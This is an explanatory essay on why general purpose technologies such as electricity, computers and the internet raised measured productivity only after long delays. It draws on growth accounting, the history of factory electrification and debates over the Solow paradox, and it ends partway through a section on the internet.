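# Why general purpose technologies pay off late: electricity, the internet and the measurement of their economic gains

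## What is a general purpose technology, and what exactly arrives late?

A general purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving for decades, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and many economists add the internet.

General purpose technologies have a reputation for paying off late. The first large central power station opened in New York in 1882, but American productivity did not begin to rise with electricity until after 1915. Large organisations had been running computers since the 1950s, yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists still disagree about why the gains took so long and how much of the delay was real. They disagree partly because several different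 things can be late, and people who say a technology "hasn't paid off yet" do not always mean the same one.

### Three marks

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) set out the definition that most later work uses. The working paper was published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995, and later writers usually cite that version. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg objected that economists had known for over three decades that technical change was the main force behind long-run growth, yet had no way in their models to distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of one more electronic gadget. They proposed that in any period a handful of technologies matter far more than the rest, and that these can be identified by three features.

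The first mark of a general purpose technology is wide use. It performs a generic function that many products and processes need. For the steam engine, and later the electric motor, that function was continuous rotary motion. For electronics it is binary logic, the switching of signals on and off. At the start, few people would have thought of sewing or polishing as a job for a rotating shaft, or of controlling the fuel mixture in a car engine as a kind of computing.

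The second mark of a general purpose technology is that it keeps improving. The price of a kilobit of computer memory, for example, fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than one cent about two decades later. Each such fall brings in users who found the older version too expensive.

The third mark is further invention by users. Progress in the core technology makes invention more profitable for the industries that use it, and their inventions make it more profitable to improve the core. Banks themselves wrote much of the early software for processing transactions, and changed their procedures to go with it. In American manufacturing, electric motors went from under 5 per cent of installed horsepower at the turn of the century to over 80 per cent by 1930. They made energy cheaper and also let owners redesign their factories.

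Each side's inventions benefit the other, but neither side takes that benefit into account. A motor manufacturer deciding how much to spend on a better motor considers its extra sales, although much of the saving will go to its customers. A factory owner deciding whether to rebuild around electric motors considers only that factory, although a bigger market for motors will pay for improvements that every other factory will share. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modelled this as a game in which each side takes the other's decisions as given, and described the result as "too little, too late". Both sides invent less than would be best for them jointly, and uncertainty about what the other will invent can slow them further. Some of the delay therefore follows from the definition of a general purpose technology, because its value depends on inventions that other people must first decide to make.

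The internet meets all three conditions fairly clearly. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world's population, were using it in 2026 (ITU, 2026). Its continued improvement can be traced through the numbered series of standards and technical notes published by the engineers who maintain it. In *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet*, Simcoe (2015) counted these documents from 1969 to 2011 and found a burst in the early 1970s, a lull of almost fifteen years, and steady growth from about 1990. A count of documents is a rough proxy for inventive effort, but the pattern fits what historians know of the network's use.

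Bresnahan (2015), in *Comment on "Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet"*, gives the World Wide Web and the web browser as examples of invention by users. Outsiders built both on top of the existing network without needing permission or a contract. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, strongly disapproved of the browser once Netscape had turned it into a commercial product, so requiring his consent would have worked badly. An open design avoids part of the coordination problem because nobody has to negotiate before trying something.

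Many useful inventions don't meet the definition of a general purpose technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, give the light bulb as an example. Productivity grows faster while homes and workshops are installing bulbs, but the effect fades once nearly everyone has them. The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, kept prompting new inventions and so sustained growth for much longer. Light bulbs are easily widespread enough to qualify, but they fall short mainly because they prompted too few inventions in other industries.

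More surprisingly, the telephone may not be a general purpose technology either. *The Internet as a general-purpose technology* (Clarke, Qiang and Xu, 2015) compared firms around the world and found that growth and productivity were substantially higher where firms had better internet access and used it more intensively. This held in high-technology and low-technology industries and among firms of all sizes. Fixed-line and mobile telephones had no robust link with firm performance. Neither finding is decisive. Well-run firms may buy more internet access, and when nearly all firms have telephones, owning one doesn't distinguish strong firms from weak ones.

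Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in a survey also titled *General Purpose Technologies*, observe that most technologies have each of the three marks to some degree, so the line between general purpose technologies and others is blurred. They found that electricity was more widely used than information technology, meaning computers and software. Information technology led on the other two marks, with prices falling at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had.

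### Output, productivity and the residual

Most claims that a technology was late are claims about productivity, so it helps to be exact about what economists measure.

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians count only final goods and services so that flour isn't counted once at the mill and again inside the loaf. To compare one year with another, they remove the effect of price changes, which gives real output. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff work a total of 30 hours and make 600 loaves, their labour productivity is 20 loaves an hour.

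Labour productivity can go up just because workers have more equipment. To separate that effect from the rest, economists use growth accounting, a method that splits the growth of output into contributions from capital (machines, buildings, software), from labour, and from whatever is left over. The starting point is a simple description of production:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, F is the rule that turns those inputs into output, and A is a multiplier. The method needs two main assumptions. Doubling both inputs has to double output, and markets have to be competitive, so that each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to production. Given those, an input's share of national income shows how strongly output responds to it, and the growth rates obey

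g_A = g_Y − (s_K × g_K) − (s_L × g_L)

where g stands for a growth rate and s for a share of income. In words, productivity growth equals output growth minus capital growth and labour growth, each weighted by its share of income. The quantity A is total factor productivity.

Suppose that in one year a country's output grows by 3 per cent, its capital by 4 per cent and its hours of work by 1 per cent, and that 30 per cent of income goes to the owners of capital and 70 per cent to workers. Capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The remaining 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1 percentage points are growth in total factor productivity.

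Labour productivity in the same country grew by about 2 per cent, because output grew by 3 per cent and hours by 1 per cent. Of those 2 points, 1.1 came from the growth in total factor productivity calculated above, and the other 0.9 came from giving each worker more capital. A firm that buys computers adds to its capital. If the computers produce just enough extra output to cover their cost, labour productivity rises but total factor productivity does not change. Total factor productivity rises only when the same capital and hours yield more than before.

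A cannot be observed directly. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) describe it as the growth in output that growth in capital and labour leaves unexplained, and they borrow an earlier economist's description of it as a "measure of our ignorance". Because A is calculated as a remainder, it also includes any errors in the other numbers. If the statisticians in the example had missed half a point of output growth, they would have reported total factor productivity growth of 0.6 per cent instead of 1.1, even though actual production would have been the same.

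### What a buyer gets beyond the price

GDP adds things up at their prices, and a price is often lower than what the thing is worth to the buyer. The difference is called consumer surplus. Suppose Anna would pay up to $30 for a street map, and a shop sells her one for $8. Her consumer surplus is $22, and the sale enters GDP as $8.

Now suppose an equally good free map appears on Anna's phone, and she stops buying the paper one. Her surplus rises to $30 and GDP falls by $8, though advertising may make up some of that drop. She is better off, but a productivity figure based on GDP will, if anything, have fallen.

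### Four delays

"Late" can refer to at least four separate stretches of time.

One delay runs from invention to wide adoption. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electric era to 1894, when electricity supplied about 1 per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, and its end to about 1929, when adoption levelled off. That is 35 years, or 47 if the count starts with the New York power station of 1882, so the length of the delay depends a good deal on the starting date chosen. The internet's numbered documents begin in 1969. Bresnahan recounts that the network mostly connected technical users in military and academic laboratories until the early 1990s, and that the mass market came in the middle to late 1990s.

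There is another delay between adopting a technology and becoming more productive with it. A firm may get little out of a new technology until it has also made the complementary investment, which is spending on the new layouts, processes, skills and software that the technology needs. The wait was long in factories that adopted electric power, because owners had to rethink the layout of the building. It can also be short. According to *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, which draws on processor records from nearly 100,000 firms, companies that moved to cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) became 33 per cent more efficient at using it within a year, and reached a stable level after four. That measure covers only how well firms used the computers they rented, which is much narrower than output per hour, but a wait of four years is much shorter than one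 of a generation.

Higher productivity can take time to appear in the statistics. If a steelworks gets more steel from the same furnaces and the same hours, and sells it, the gain appears in the next set of figures. The benefit of a free map may never appear. Between these cases are firms whose staff spend years on things that statisticians do not record as output, such as redesigned processes and new skills. Measured productivity then understates true productivity at first and overstates it later, a pattern that Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity can stay flat either because a technology is not yet useful or because its usefulness goes unrecorded, and much of the argument over computers and the internet is about which of the two economists were seeing.

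The remaining delay is between investment and profit. A technology's build-out is the heavy spending on its physical network or equipment, such as track, power stations, fibre or data centres. The people who finance it earn a return only if customers eventually pay more than the build-out cost. Large benefits do not guarantee that. Anna's $22 of surplus is a real gain, but the mapmaker receives none of it. Profit can also come early, because firms that sell equipment are paid on delivery, whatever the buyers later do with it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, describes a current case of stages moving at different speeds. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, adoption is growing fast, and prices have risen for inputs such as memory chips, while the effect on aggregate productivity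 appears small so far.

Each of these delays can be long or short regardless of the others. Jovanovic and Rousseau's comparison gives some support for this. Information technology spread more slowly than electricity had, and the productivity slowdown that came with it was deeper. The stock market collapsed suddenly early in the computer era, but nothing comparable happened early in electrification. Two technologies are a small sample, and other things were happening in both periods, including a series of European wars during electrification. Slow adoption does delay national productivity gains, though, even when every adopter benefits within a year, because the national figures cannot move much while only a few firms use a technology.

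## Why did electric power take decades to raise factory productivity?

Electric motors were running machines in American factories by 1883, yet manufacturing productivity barely responded until about 1920. Economic historians mostly attribute the delay to how factory owners used the motors. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed little else. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories, which took about forty years. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the change through the trade journals and engineering meetings of the time.

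### From one engine to a motor in every machine

In most factories of the 1870s, a single steam engine or water wheel powered every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down from those to the machines. In buildings with several floors, belts could carry power up through holes in the ceilings. *Line Shafts and Belts* (Weber 2003) describes another method, a vertical main shaft that rose from the engine at the bottom.

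The engine and its shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were working. Turning the shafts alone used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, according to various estimates. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the work called for a different order. Since longer shafts wasted more power, owners had good reason to keep the machines close to the engine, often by stacking them on several floors.

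The earliest electric factories kept nearly all of this equipment and connected a motor to the existing line shaft. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver. Small workshops also gained, because small steam engines burned a lot of fuel for the power they produced. Printers and clothing makers liked the cleanliness and steady speed of electric motors. A large factory with a good steam engine had little reason to switch, because steam was still cheaper at that scale.

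During the 1890s some owners replaced the long shafts with group drive, in which each group of machines had its own short shaft and motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to use it on a large scale, with 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. An idle shop could now switch off its motors, and a shop working late no longer had to turn the shafts of the whole plant. A breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Fire spread less easily without belt holes in the floors, so many owners paid lower insurance premiums.

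Group drive typically cut the coal bill by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was 0.75 per cent of total cost, too little to persuade owners to tear down working factories.

The last step was unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. A motor shared by a group of machines only has to cover their average load, because they rarely all need full power at once, but a machine's own motor has to cover its peak load. Unit drive therefore needed five to seven times as much motor capacity and usually cost somewhat more to install. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines.

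With its own electric motor, a machine could stand anywhere a wire could reach. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that a part moved from one operation to the next without doubling back. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy work over any part of the floor. A speaker at an engineers' meeting in 1895 said that getting such work in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it. Operators could change speed without leaving their work to shift a belt. A growing firm could add a new section without rehanging shafts, which, according to one historian, was the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company of Connecticut made the change.

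Unit drive also allowed lighter factory buildings, because roofs and walls no longer had to carry heavy shafting. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) connects unit drive with the single-storey factory, in which materials flow in a line from one end to the other. Group drive had already given factories some freedom in layout. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which a single engine and its belts could hardly have served. But under group drive the machines still had to line up beneath a shaft, and the ceiling still had to hold it. Only unit drive removed both limits. Factories often mixed the two systems, and Ford's Highland Park plant, the model for mass production, did so too.

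In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports and said that electric power often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The manufacturers were early enthusiasts describing their own factories, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Even a third of the reported gain would have been worth many times the saving on coal.

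### David's argument

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David answered Solow's remark about computers by comparing them to electricity. He argued that a new general purpose technology needs a long transition because it pays off fully only after many other things have changed around it. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restates the argument with figures.

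According to David, Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors made up well under 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power capacity of American manufacturing. Their share was roughly 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. According to Devine, it reached 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and about 78 per cent in 1929. David thinks the number of motors driving tools on the factory floor matters more, and that narrower measure passed 50 per cent only in the 1920s.

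Productivity growth accelerated in the same decade. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth then slowed to slightly under 2 per cent a year.

Part of David's case is simple algebra. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of production by 30 per cent, and a share *d* of all output uses it. Average cost, compared with the old method, is then 1 − 0.3*d*. Productivity is the inverse of that, and it grows at the rate

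0.3 × (yearly rise in *d*) ÷ (1 − 0.3*d*)

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, with adoption fastest around the middle. Productivity growth depends on how fast inputs per unit of output are falling, relative to their current level. The yearly fall is largest when half of output uses the new method. The level is still shrinking at that point, so productivity growth peaks a little later, when about 54 per cent of output uses the new method on the standard version of the curve. A technology used for 5 per cent of output can't raise national productivity much, however good it is.

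David also argues that the statistics missed some of the early benefit. In the early years of a general purpose technology, firms often use it to improve their goods and services, and official figures measure such improvements poorly. David and Wright's examples include electric light, which was safer than gas, and the electric railways that replaced horse-drawn trams. Consumers therefore began to benefit a little earlier than the figures for factory output suggest.

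### Why the owners waited

Owners were not being stupid or timid. Most of them already had a factory, and the old one still worked.

In a hypothetical example, an owner runs a steam factory for $100,000 a year. The building is paid for and has no other use. A new electric factory would cost $85,000 a year to run, plus $25,000 a year in interest and wear on the new building and motors. The owner keeps the steam factory because switching would raise the annual cost to $110,000. A newcomer with no factory has to pay for a building either way. If a steam factory would cost the newcomer $20,000 a year in interest and wear, its total annual cost would be $120,000, so the newcomer builds the electric one. Both choose the cheaper option, and the new design spreads only as fast as old factories wear out and new ones open.

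David and Wright think this was the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Devine similarly found that power companies had little success selling to manufacturers who already generated their own electricity, and much more with firms that were putting up new buildings.

Electricity from power companies was also expensive for a long time, where it was available at all. By David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. Large steam turbines made power cheaper to produce, and long-distance lines let one station serve many towns. Power companies also largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could raise money for regional networks. The share of power for factory motors that was bought rather than generated on site rose from 36 per cent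 in 1909 to 57 per cent in 1919.

The machines were another obstacle. Toolmakers had always built them with pulleys for belts, and in 1901 they generally did not make tools that could connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. The cheapest and simplest motors, which ran on alternating current, had a fixed speed, so they were of little use for driving machine tools until factories moved from general-purpose tools to machines that did one job all day.

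Knowledge was also scarce. Installing a motor didn't automatically bring gains, and somebody had to work out a new arrangement for each plant. Engineers argued over group drive and unit drive at meetings from 1895 to 1904, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought the choice depended on the factory. Some power companies supplied the expertise themselves. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free.

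Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's description of innovation that comes "too little, too late" fits factory electrification. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign lathes for customers without motors, and lathes built around belts gave those customers less reason to buy motors.

### Was it really the motors?

The account fits the dates well, but that doesn't prove it. Devine reprints the economist John Kendrick's indexes of output, capital and hours worked in American manufacturing, which we can use for a rough check with the growth accounting formula from the previous section. The table is based on the same assumption as the example there, that 30 per cent of income goes to capital and 70 per cent to labour.

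| American manufacturing | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, growth per year | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Capital, growth per year | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Hours worked, growth per year | 2.3% | −0.5% |
| Total factor productivity, growth per year | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Electric motors' share of power capacity, start to end | 25% to 53% | 53% to 78% |

The productivity figures are very close to David and Wright's. The motors' share (bottom row) rose by 28 percentage points in the first decade and 25 in the second, yet productivity stagnated in the first and boomed in the second. The algebra of the S-curve can't account for a difference that large, so the number of motors can't be the whole explanation.

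David argues that productivity depended on how factories used the motors, and that unit drive became common only after the First World War. This is plausible, and David found a strong association between the use of motors on the factory floor and the productivity surge of the 1920s. But nobody ever collected full statistics on unit drive, the most important variable in this explanation, so Devine had to infer its timing from debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the growth of the power companies.

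Other evidence points towards a common cause. Of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, 13 had faster productivity growth in the 1920s than in the decade before, and the exception, transport equipment, had already had its surge. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises evenly across industries, like dough with yeast in it, and growth that pops up here and there, like mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s looks like the even kind. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909, and this improvement was associated with electrification.

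Changes in the labour market were also affecting nearly every factory. More than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the decade before 1914, but the war stopped most immigration and new laws in the 1920s kept it low. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier. Employers had to get more out of each hour, so they hired more carefully, and workers stayed longer. David and Wright regard a purely technological explanation as inadequate, and argue that electrification and the changes in the labour market strengthened each other. For example, a fast, continuous production line needs reliable workers, and a firm that pays high wages has more to gain from a fast line. Their account is convincing, but it makes it very difficult to say how much of the 5 per cent is due to electricity.

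### Britain, Japan and steam

If electrification caused the surge, other countries should have had one too. In Britain, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 1873 to 1913 and 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group, as the theory suggests. But the British surge was far weaker than the American one, even though British factories had caught up in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright partly attribute the difference to schooling. American employers could hire high school graduates who learned new routines quickly, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them.

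Japanese factories adopted electric power faster, and by 1930 the change was more complete there than in the United States. Many of Japan's small weaving sheds and match factories had never owned a steam engine and mechanised directly with small electric motors. The economist Ryoshin Minami estimates that Japanese manufacturing productivity grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3 per cent in the 1920s and 2.2 per cent in the 1930s. Older estimates show slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer Minami's figures, partly because they adjust for changes in working hours. Japan supports the link between electrification and faster productivity growth only if they are right to do so.

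The Japanese figures also suggest that part of the American delay was bad luck. Japan's rise was smoother, and David and Wright suspect that the First World War held back American investment in new factories during the 1910s, pushing several years of progress into the 1920s. If so, the war was partly responsible for the flat decade before the boom, and one wouldn't expect that part of the delay to recur with another technology.

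Steam shows that a general purpose technology doesn't always require a new kind of factory. When American manufacturers moved from water wheels to steam engines, mostly before 1870, the engine turned the same shafts and belts as the wheel had. Devine found no reorganisation comparable to the one that came with electricity. Owners chose steam because it freed them from rivers and dry seasons, and because of its direct cost. David notes that from the 1830s to the 1880s most of the growth in American labour productivity came from giving workers more capital, and that total factor productivity grew little by later standards. These figures cover the whole economy, so they don't isolate steam, but they show that decades of heavy mechanisation could raise output per hour without a productivity surge like that of the 1920s.

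### Can the dynamo stand for the computer?

Economists still use electrification as a model. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a study of jobs, cites Devine and David as evidence that a technology's technical readiness and its wider economic effects come at different times. Sceptics have asked since the 1990s whether electricity and computing are similar enough for this comparison.

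Computers provided 0.56 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. On this measure, David's comparison puts the American economy of the late 1980s at about the same stage of computerisation as its factories had reached in electrification around 1900. Solow's complaint therefore came at a stage equivalent to some two decades before the productivity surge from electric power.

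One objection to comparing computers with electric motors is that computers spread much faster. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5 to 38 per cent of factory power, and computers took 18 years to make the same rise. David replied that the computer figures include improvements in quality, while a count of horsepower doesn't. He preferred to compare computers with the motors that drove tools. Those motors' share grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, and the computers' share grew by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. The similarity is less convincing than it looks, because David got the 1997 share by extending the trend of 1990 to 1992.

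The economist Jack Triplett also objected that computer prices fell far faster than electricity prices ever did. David pointed to an estimate that the price of computer services, which covers software as well as hardware, fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993. Electricity prices fell almost as fast in the decade after 1902, and faster in the decade after that. Triplett thought the estimate understated the fall, and David answered that bulky software used up much of the hardware's extra speed. This reply applies only to that measure, and it does not explain the far larger gap that Jovanovic and Rousseau found.

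David's better argument is that the speed of both transitions depended on how hard it was to change everything around the new technology, such as buildings, skills and habits of work. It doesn't depend on prices, because cheap computers don't make an office easier to reorganise. He also compared group drive to the way many firms first used personal computers, as terminals for their existing mainframes. The argument's weakness is that there is no agreed measure of how hard it is to reorganise, so it is difficult to prove wrong.

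David claimed less for the comparison than many people who cite it. He thought it could show that 1990 was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a productivity surge must follow or when it would come. He also warned that close matches between the two sets of figures were probably coincidence.

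## When did computers and the internet show up in productivity figures?

American labour productivity began to grow faster around 1995, fourteen years after the personal computer came on the market and eight years after Solow's remark. In his 2018 talk *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Syverson put growth at 2.9 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 per cent a year after that. Economists broadly agree that computers caused a large part of the rise, but disagree about how much of it came from using computers and how much from making them. The internet's share is even harder to isolate.

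### The Solow paradox

American companies in most industries spent more on computers from the early 1980s, but their stock of computers was still small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that computers made up about 5 per cent of the value of business equipment in the late 1980s, and half that ten years earlier. David's figure of 13.8 per cent for 1990 is higher because it measures the services that equipment provides in a year, not its value. Computers go out of date quickly, so each dollar's worth has to provide far more services in a year than a dollar's worth of longer-lasting equipment, such as lathes.

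Solow's remark, known as the Solow paradox, appeared in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987. It had force because productivity growth was already weak. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) cites productivity growth of 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 in American business outside farming, the sector that most of these figures cover. From 1974 to 1995 it was a little over half that.

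Economists offered several explanations. Paul Krugman wrote in 1993 that either the technology was overrated or its effect had yet to arrive. He thought it was overrated, and worried that productivity growth might fall further. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon had already concluded in 1988 that growing measurement error accounted for only a small part of the slowdown.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 1994 that the apparent puzzle came from unrealistic expectations. They set out the arithmetic again in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year, but hardware earned only 1.4 per cent of income. It therefore added 0.17 × 1.4, or about a quarter of a percentage point, to annual output growth. Because hardware's share of income was so small, even this rapid growth could do little for national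 productivity.

The productivity surge had begun by the time Krugman's pessimism became the standard view, but the official figures did not yet show it. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that publishes American productivity figures, estimated that productivity had grown by 0.8 per cent in 1996. A year later, with new survey data on working hours and better figures for output, it raised the estimate to 1.9 per cent. By 2007 it had raised the estimate for 1996 to 2.7 per cent.

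The error also affected government budget forecasts. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for the US Congress, expected productivity to grow by 1.2 per cent a year over the next decade. Four years later it expected 2.7 per cent. Its projection for the 2007 federal budget went from a deficit of $278 billion to a surplus of $573 billion, and much of that change came from the higher productivity forecast.

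Late revisions to the data explain why economists were still discussing the paradox in 1997, but not the paradox Solow saw, because the revised figures still show low growth in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Making computers and using them

Growth accounting can separate the effect of using computers, which counts as extra capital, from the effect of making computers and chips more efficiently, which counts as total factor productivity. Anything else that affects productivity is counted in the total factor productivity of the rest of the economy.

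To measure the effect of computer use, economists have to estimate how much income computers earn, because nobody can observe it. Oliner and Sichel assumed that firms keep buying computers until the last one earns the same net return as any other asset. In 1997 that return was about 4 per cent. A personal computer also lost about 30 per cent of its value a year through depreciation, and another 34 per cent because new computers kept getting cheaper. To be worth buying, it had to earn 68 per cent of its price in a year, or $1,360 for a $2,000 machine.

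The estimated contribution of computer use depends on firms having bought sensibly. If they bought machines nobody needed, the method would still assign those machines 68 per cent, and the waste would appear elsewhere as weak total factor productivity.

Oliner and Sichel estimated productivity growth among computer and chip makers from the prices of their products. If chips get cheaper every year while wages and materials do not, manufacturers must be getting more chips out of the same inputs, or they would go out of business. A slump in demand can also lower prices, and the economic crises in Asia and Latin America in 1997 and 1998 may have done so. But the profit margin of Intel, the largest chip maker, rose from 20 per cent in 1990–95 to 25 per cent in 1996–99, which is hard to reconcile with a slump.

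Labour productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed almost half a point to the use of information technology (hardware, software and communication equipment) and another quarter of a point to more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them. Together these make up about two thirds of the rise, and nearly all the rest was faster growth in total factor productivity elsewhere. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) also traced the gains in total factor productivity largely to the industries that make information technology.

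Other estimates of the contribution from using computer hardware ranged from less than zero to over 0.8 percentage points of output growth a year. Much of the spread came from different accounting assumptions. Karl Whelan got the highest figure by assuming that an old computer is as useful as a new one of the same power until its owner scraps it. Oliner and Sichel allowed for some decline with age and got about 0.6. Jorgenson and Stiroh got 0.36, partly because they counted the services of owner-occupied homes as output, which makes business computers a smaller share of the total. They also assumed that a new computer contributes nothing until the following year.

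Michael Kiley's disagreement was more serious. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's normal work, and does so more when firms are buying more of them. In his model, this disruption had outweighed the gains from computers since the mid-1970s. The net contribution of computers would turn positive, at about half a point a year, only when the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought this overstated the cost of getting started. Old computer systems also need support and training, so the costs wouldn't mostly disappear after the boom.

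Gordon thought that making computers explained the entire acceleration in the productivity trend, and that using them had added nothing. To estimate the trend, he subtracted the gain that usually comes in a boom, when firms get more work out of the people they already employ, and adjusted for changes in how statisticians measured prices. His estimate of the contribution from making computers was very close to Oliner and Sichel's, at around 0.3 percentage points. They disagreed about whether the rest of the acceleration was lasting or temporary, and in 2000 the boom was still going.

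Productivity kept growing fast until about 2004, after the boom had ended, so the business cycle can't have been the main cause of the fast growth. But spending on information technology also fell after the crash of 2000, so growth should have slowed if computer investment alone explained it. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) repeated the exercise with a longer run of data. The last row of the table combines the paper's smaller items.

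| Contribution to growth, percentage points a year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using information technology | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making information technology | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total factor productivity in other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other capital, workers' skills and adjustments | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| **Labour productivity growth** | **1.56** | **3.06** | **1.56** |

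On these figures, computers were in the productivity statistics all along, accounting for about half of all growth in labour productivity from 1974 to 1995. The weakness was in the rest of the economy, where total factor productivity hardly grew until 1995. Its faster growth after that provided about half of the acceleration in labour productivity, and information technology provided the rest.

The main question is what caused the half that came from other industries. It may have been computers again, because firms that had spent years redesigning their work around them were now getting the benefit. In that case the productivity J-curve applies, and the accounts attribute the gain to the wrong source. Or it may have been something else, such as better management in shops and warehouses. Growth accounting can't settle this, because it calculates the figure as whatever growth is left after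 subtracting the contributions it can measure.

### Estimating the lag

Another approach is to measure how long an industry's productivity takes to rise after the industry invests. Elsie Peng, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, did this in a research note dated 1 July 2026. *The Time Lag from Innovation to a Productivity Boom* (Zhao, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of her results.

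Peng used data on many industries over many years to compare each industry's investment in information and communications technology, as a share of its capital stock, with its measured productivity growth in the years that followed. National figures contain only one surge, but the industry data let her compare early investors, such as professional services, wholesale trade, transport and finance, with industries that waited. An extra percentage point of investment went with slightly lower productivity growth for the first four years. The benefit became clear only around year eight and peaked near year twelve, when it added about 0.6 percentage points to growth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, adds that growth was flat between years four and eight.

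Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive until competition increased in the 1990s. Networks were of limited use until enough people had joined them. The largest obstacle was reorganisation. Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of complementary investment, about two thirds of it in software and databases and the rest in changing how people worked. Spending on reorganisation rose only from the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most had spent the most on redesigning their work, but had not necessarily bought hardware early or spent heavily on it. Factory owners had a similar experience with electric motors.

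The estimate is useful, but I'd be cautious about treating twelve years as a general rule. Industries chose how much to invest, and those that invested heavily may have been improving faster for other reasons. A comparison between industries also misses any gain that reached all of them equally. Because Peng used measured productivity, some of the early dip may come from the productivity J-curve rather than a real loss. Kiley's disputed result also shows a cost followed by a benefit.

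A bigger problem is that part of what looks like a twelve-year learning period may have been a wait for cheaper equipment and a bigger network. Twelve years after the mid-1980s is the late 1990s, when equipment prices were falling fast and the internet was reaching a mass public. A firm that bought its computers in 1985 and one that bought them in 1991 may both have had to wait until 1997 to see the gains. Another technology needn't have the same wait, since it may start out cheap or be useful to a firm even if other firms don't have it.

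### The internet on its own

National accounts have no separate category for the internet. The closest category in Byrne and colleagues' figures is communication equipment, whose use added 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1995 and 0.13 from 1995 to 2004. This category excludes the servers, personal computers and software that the internet also needed, and it includes telephone exchanges that had little to do with the internet.

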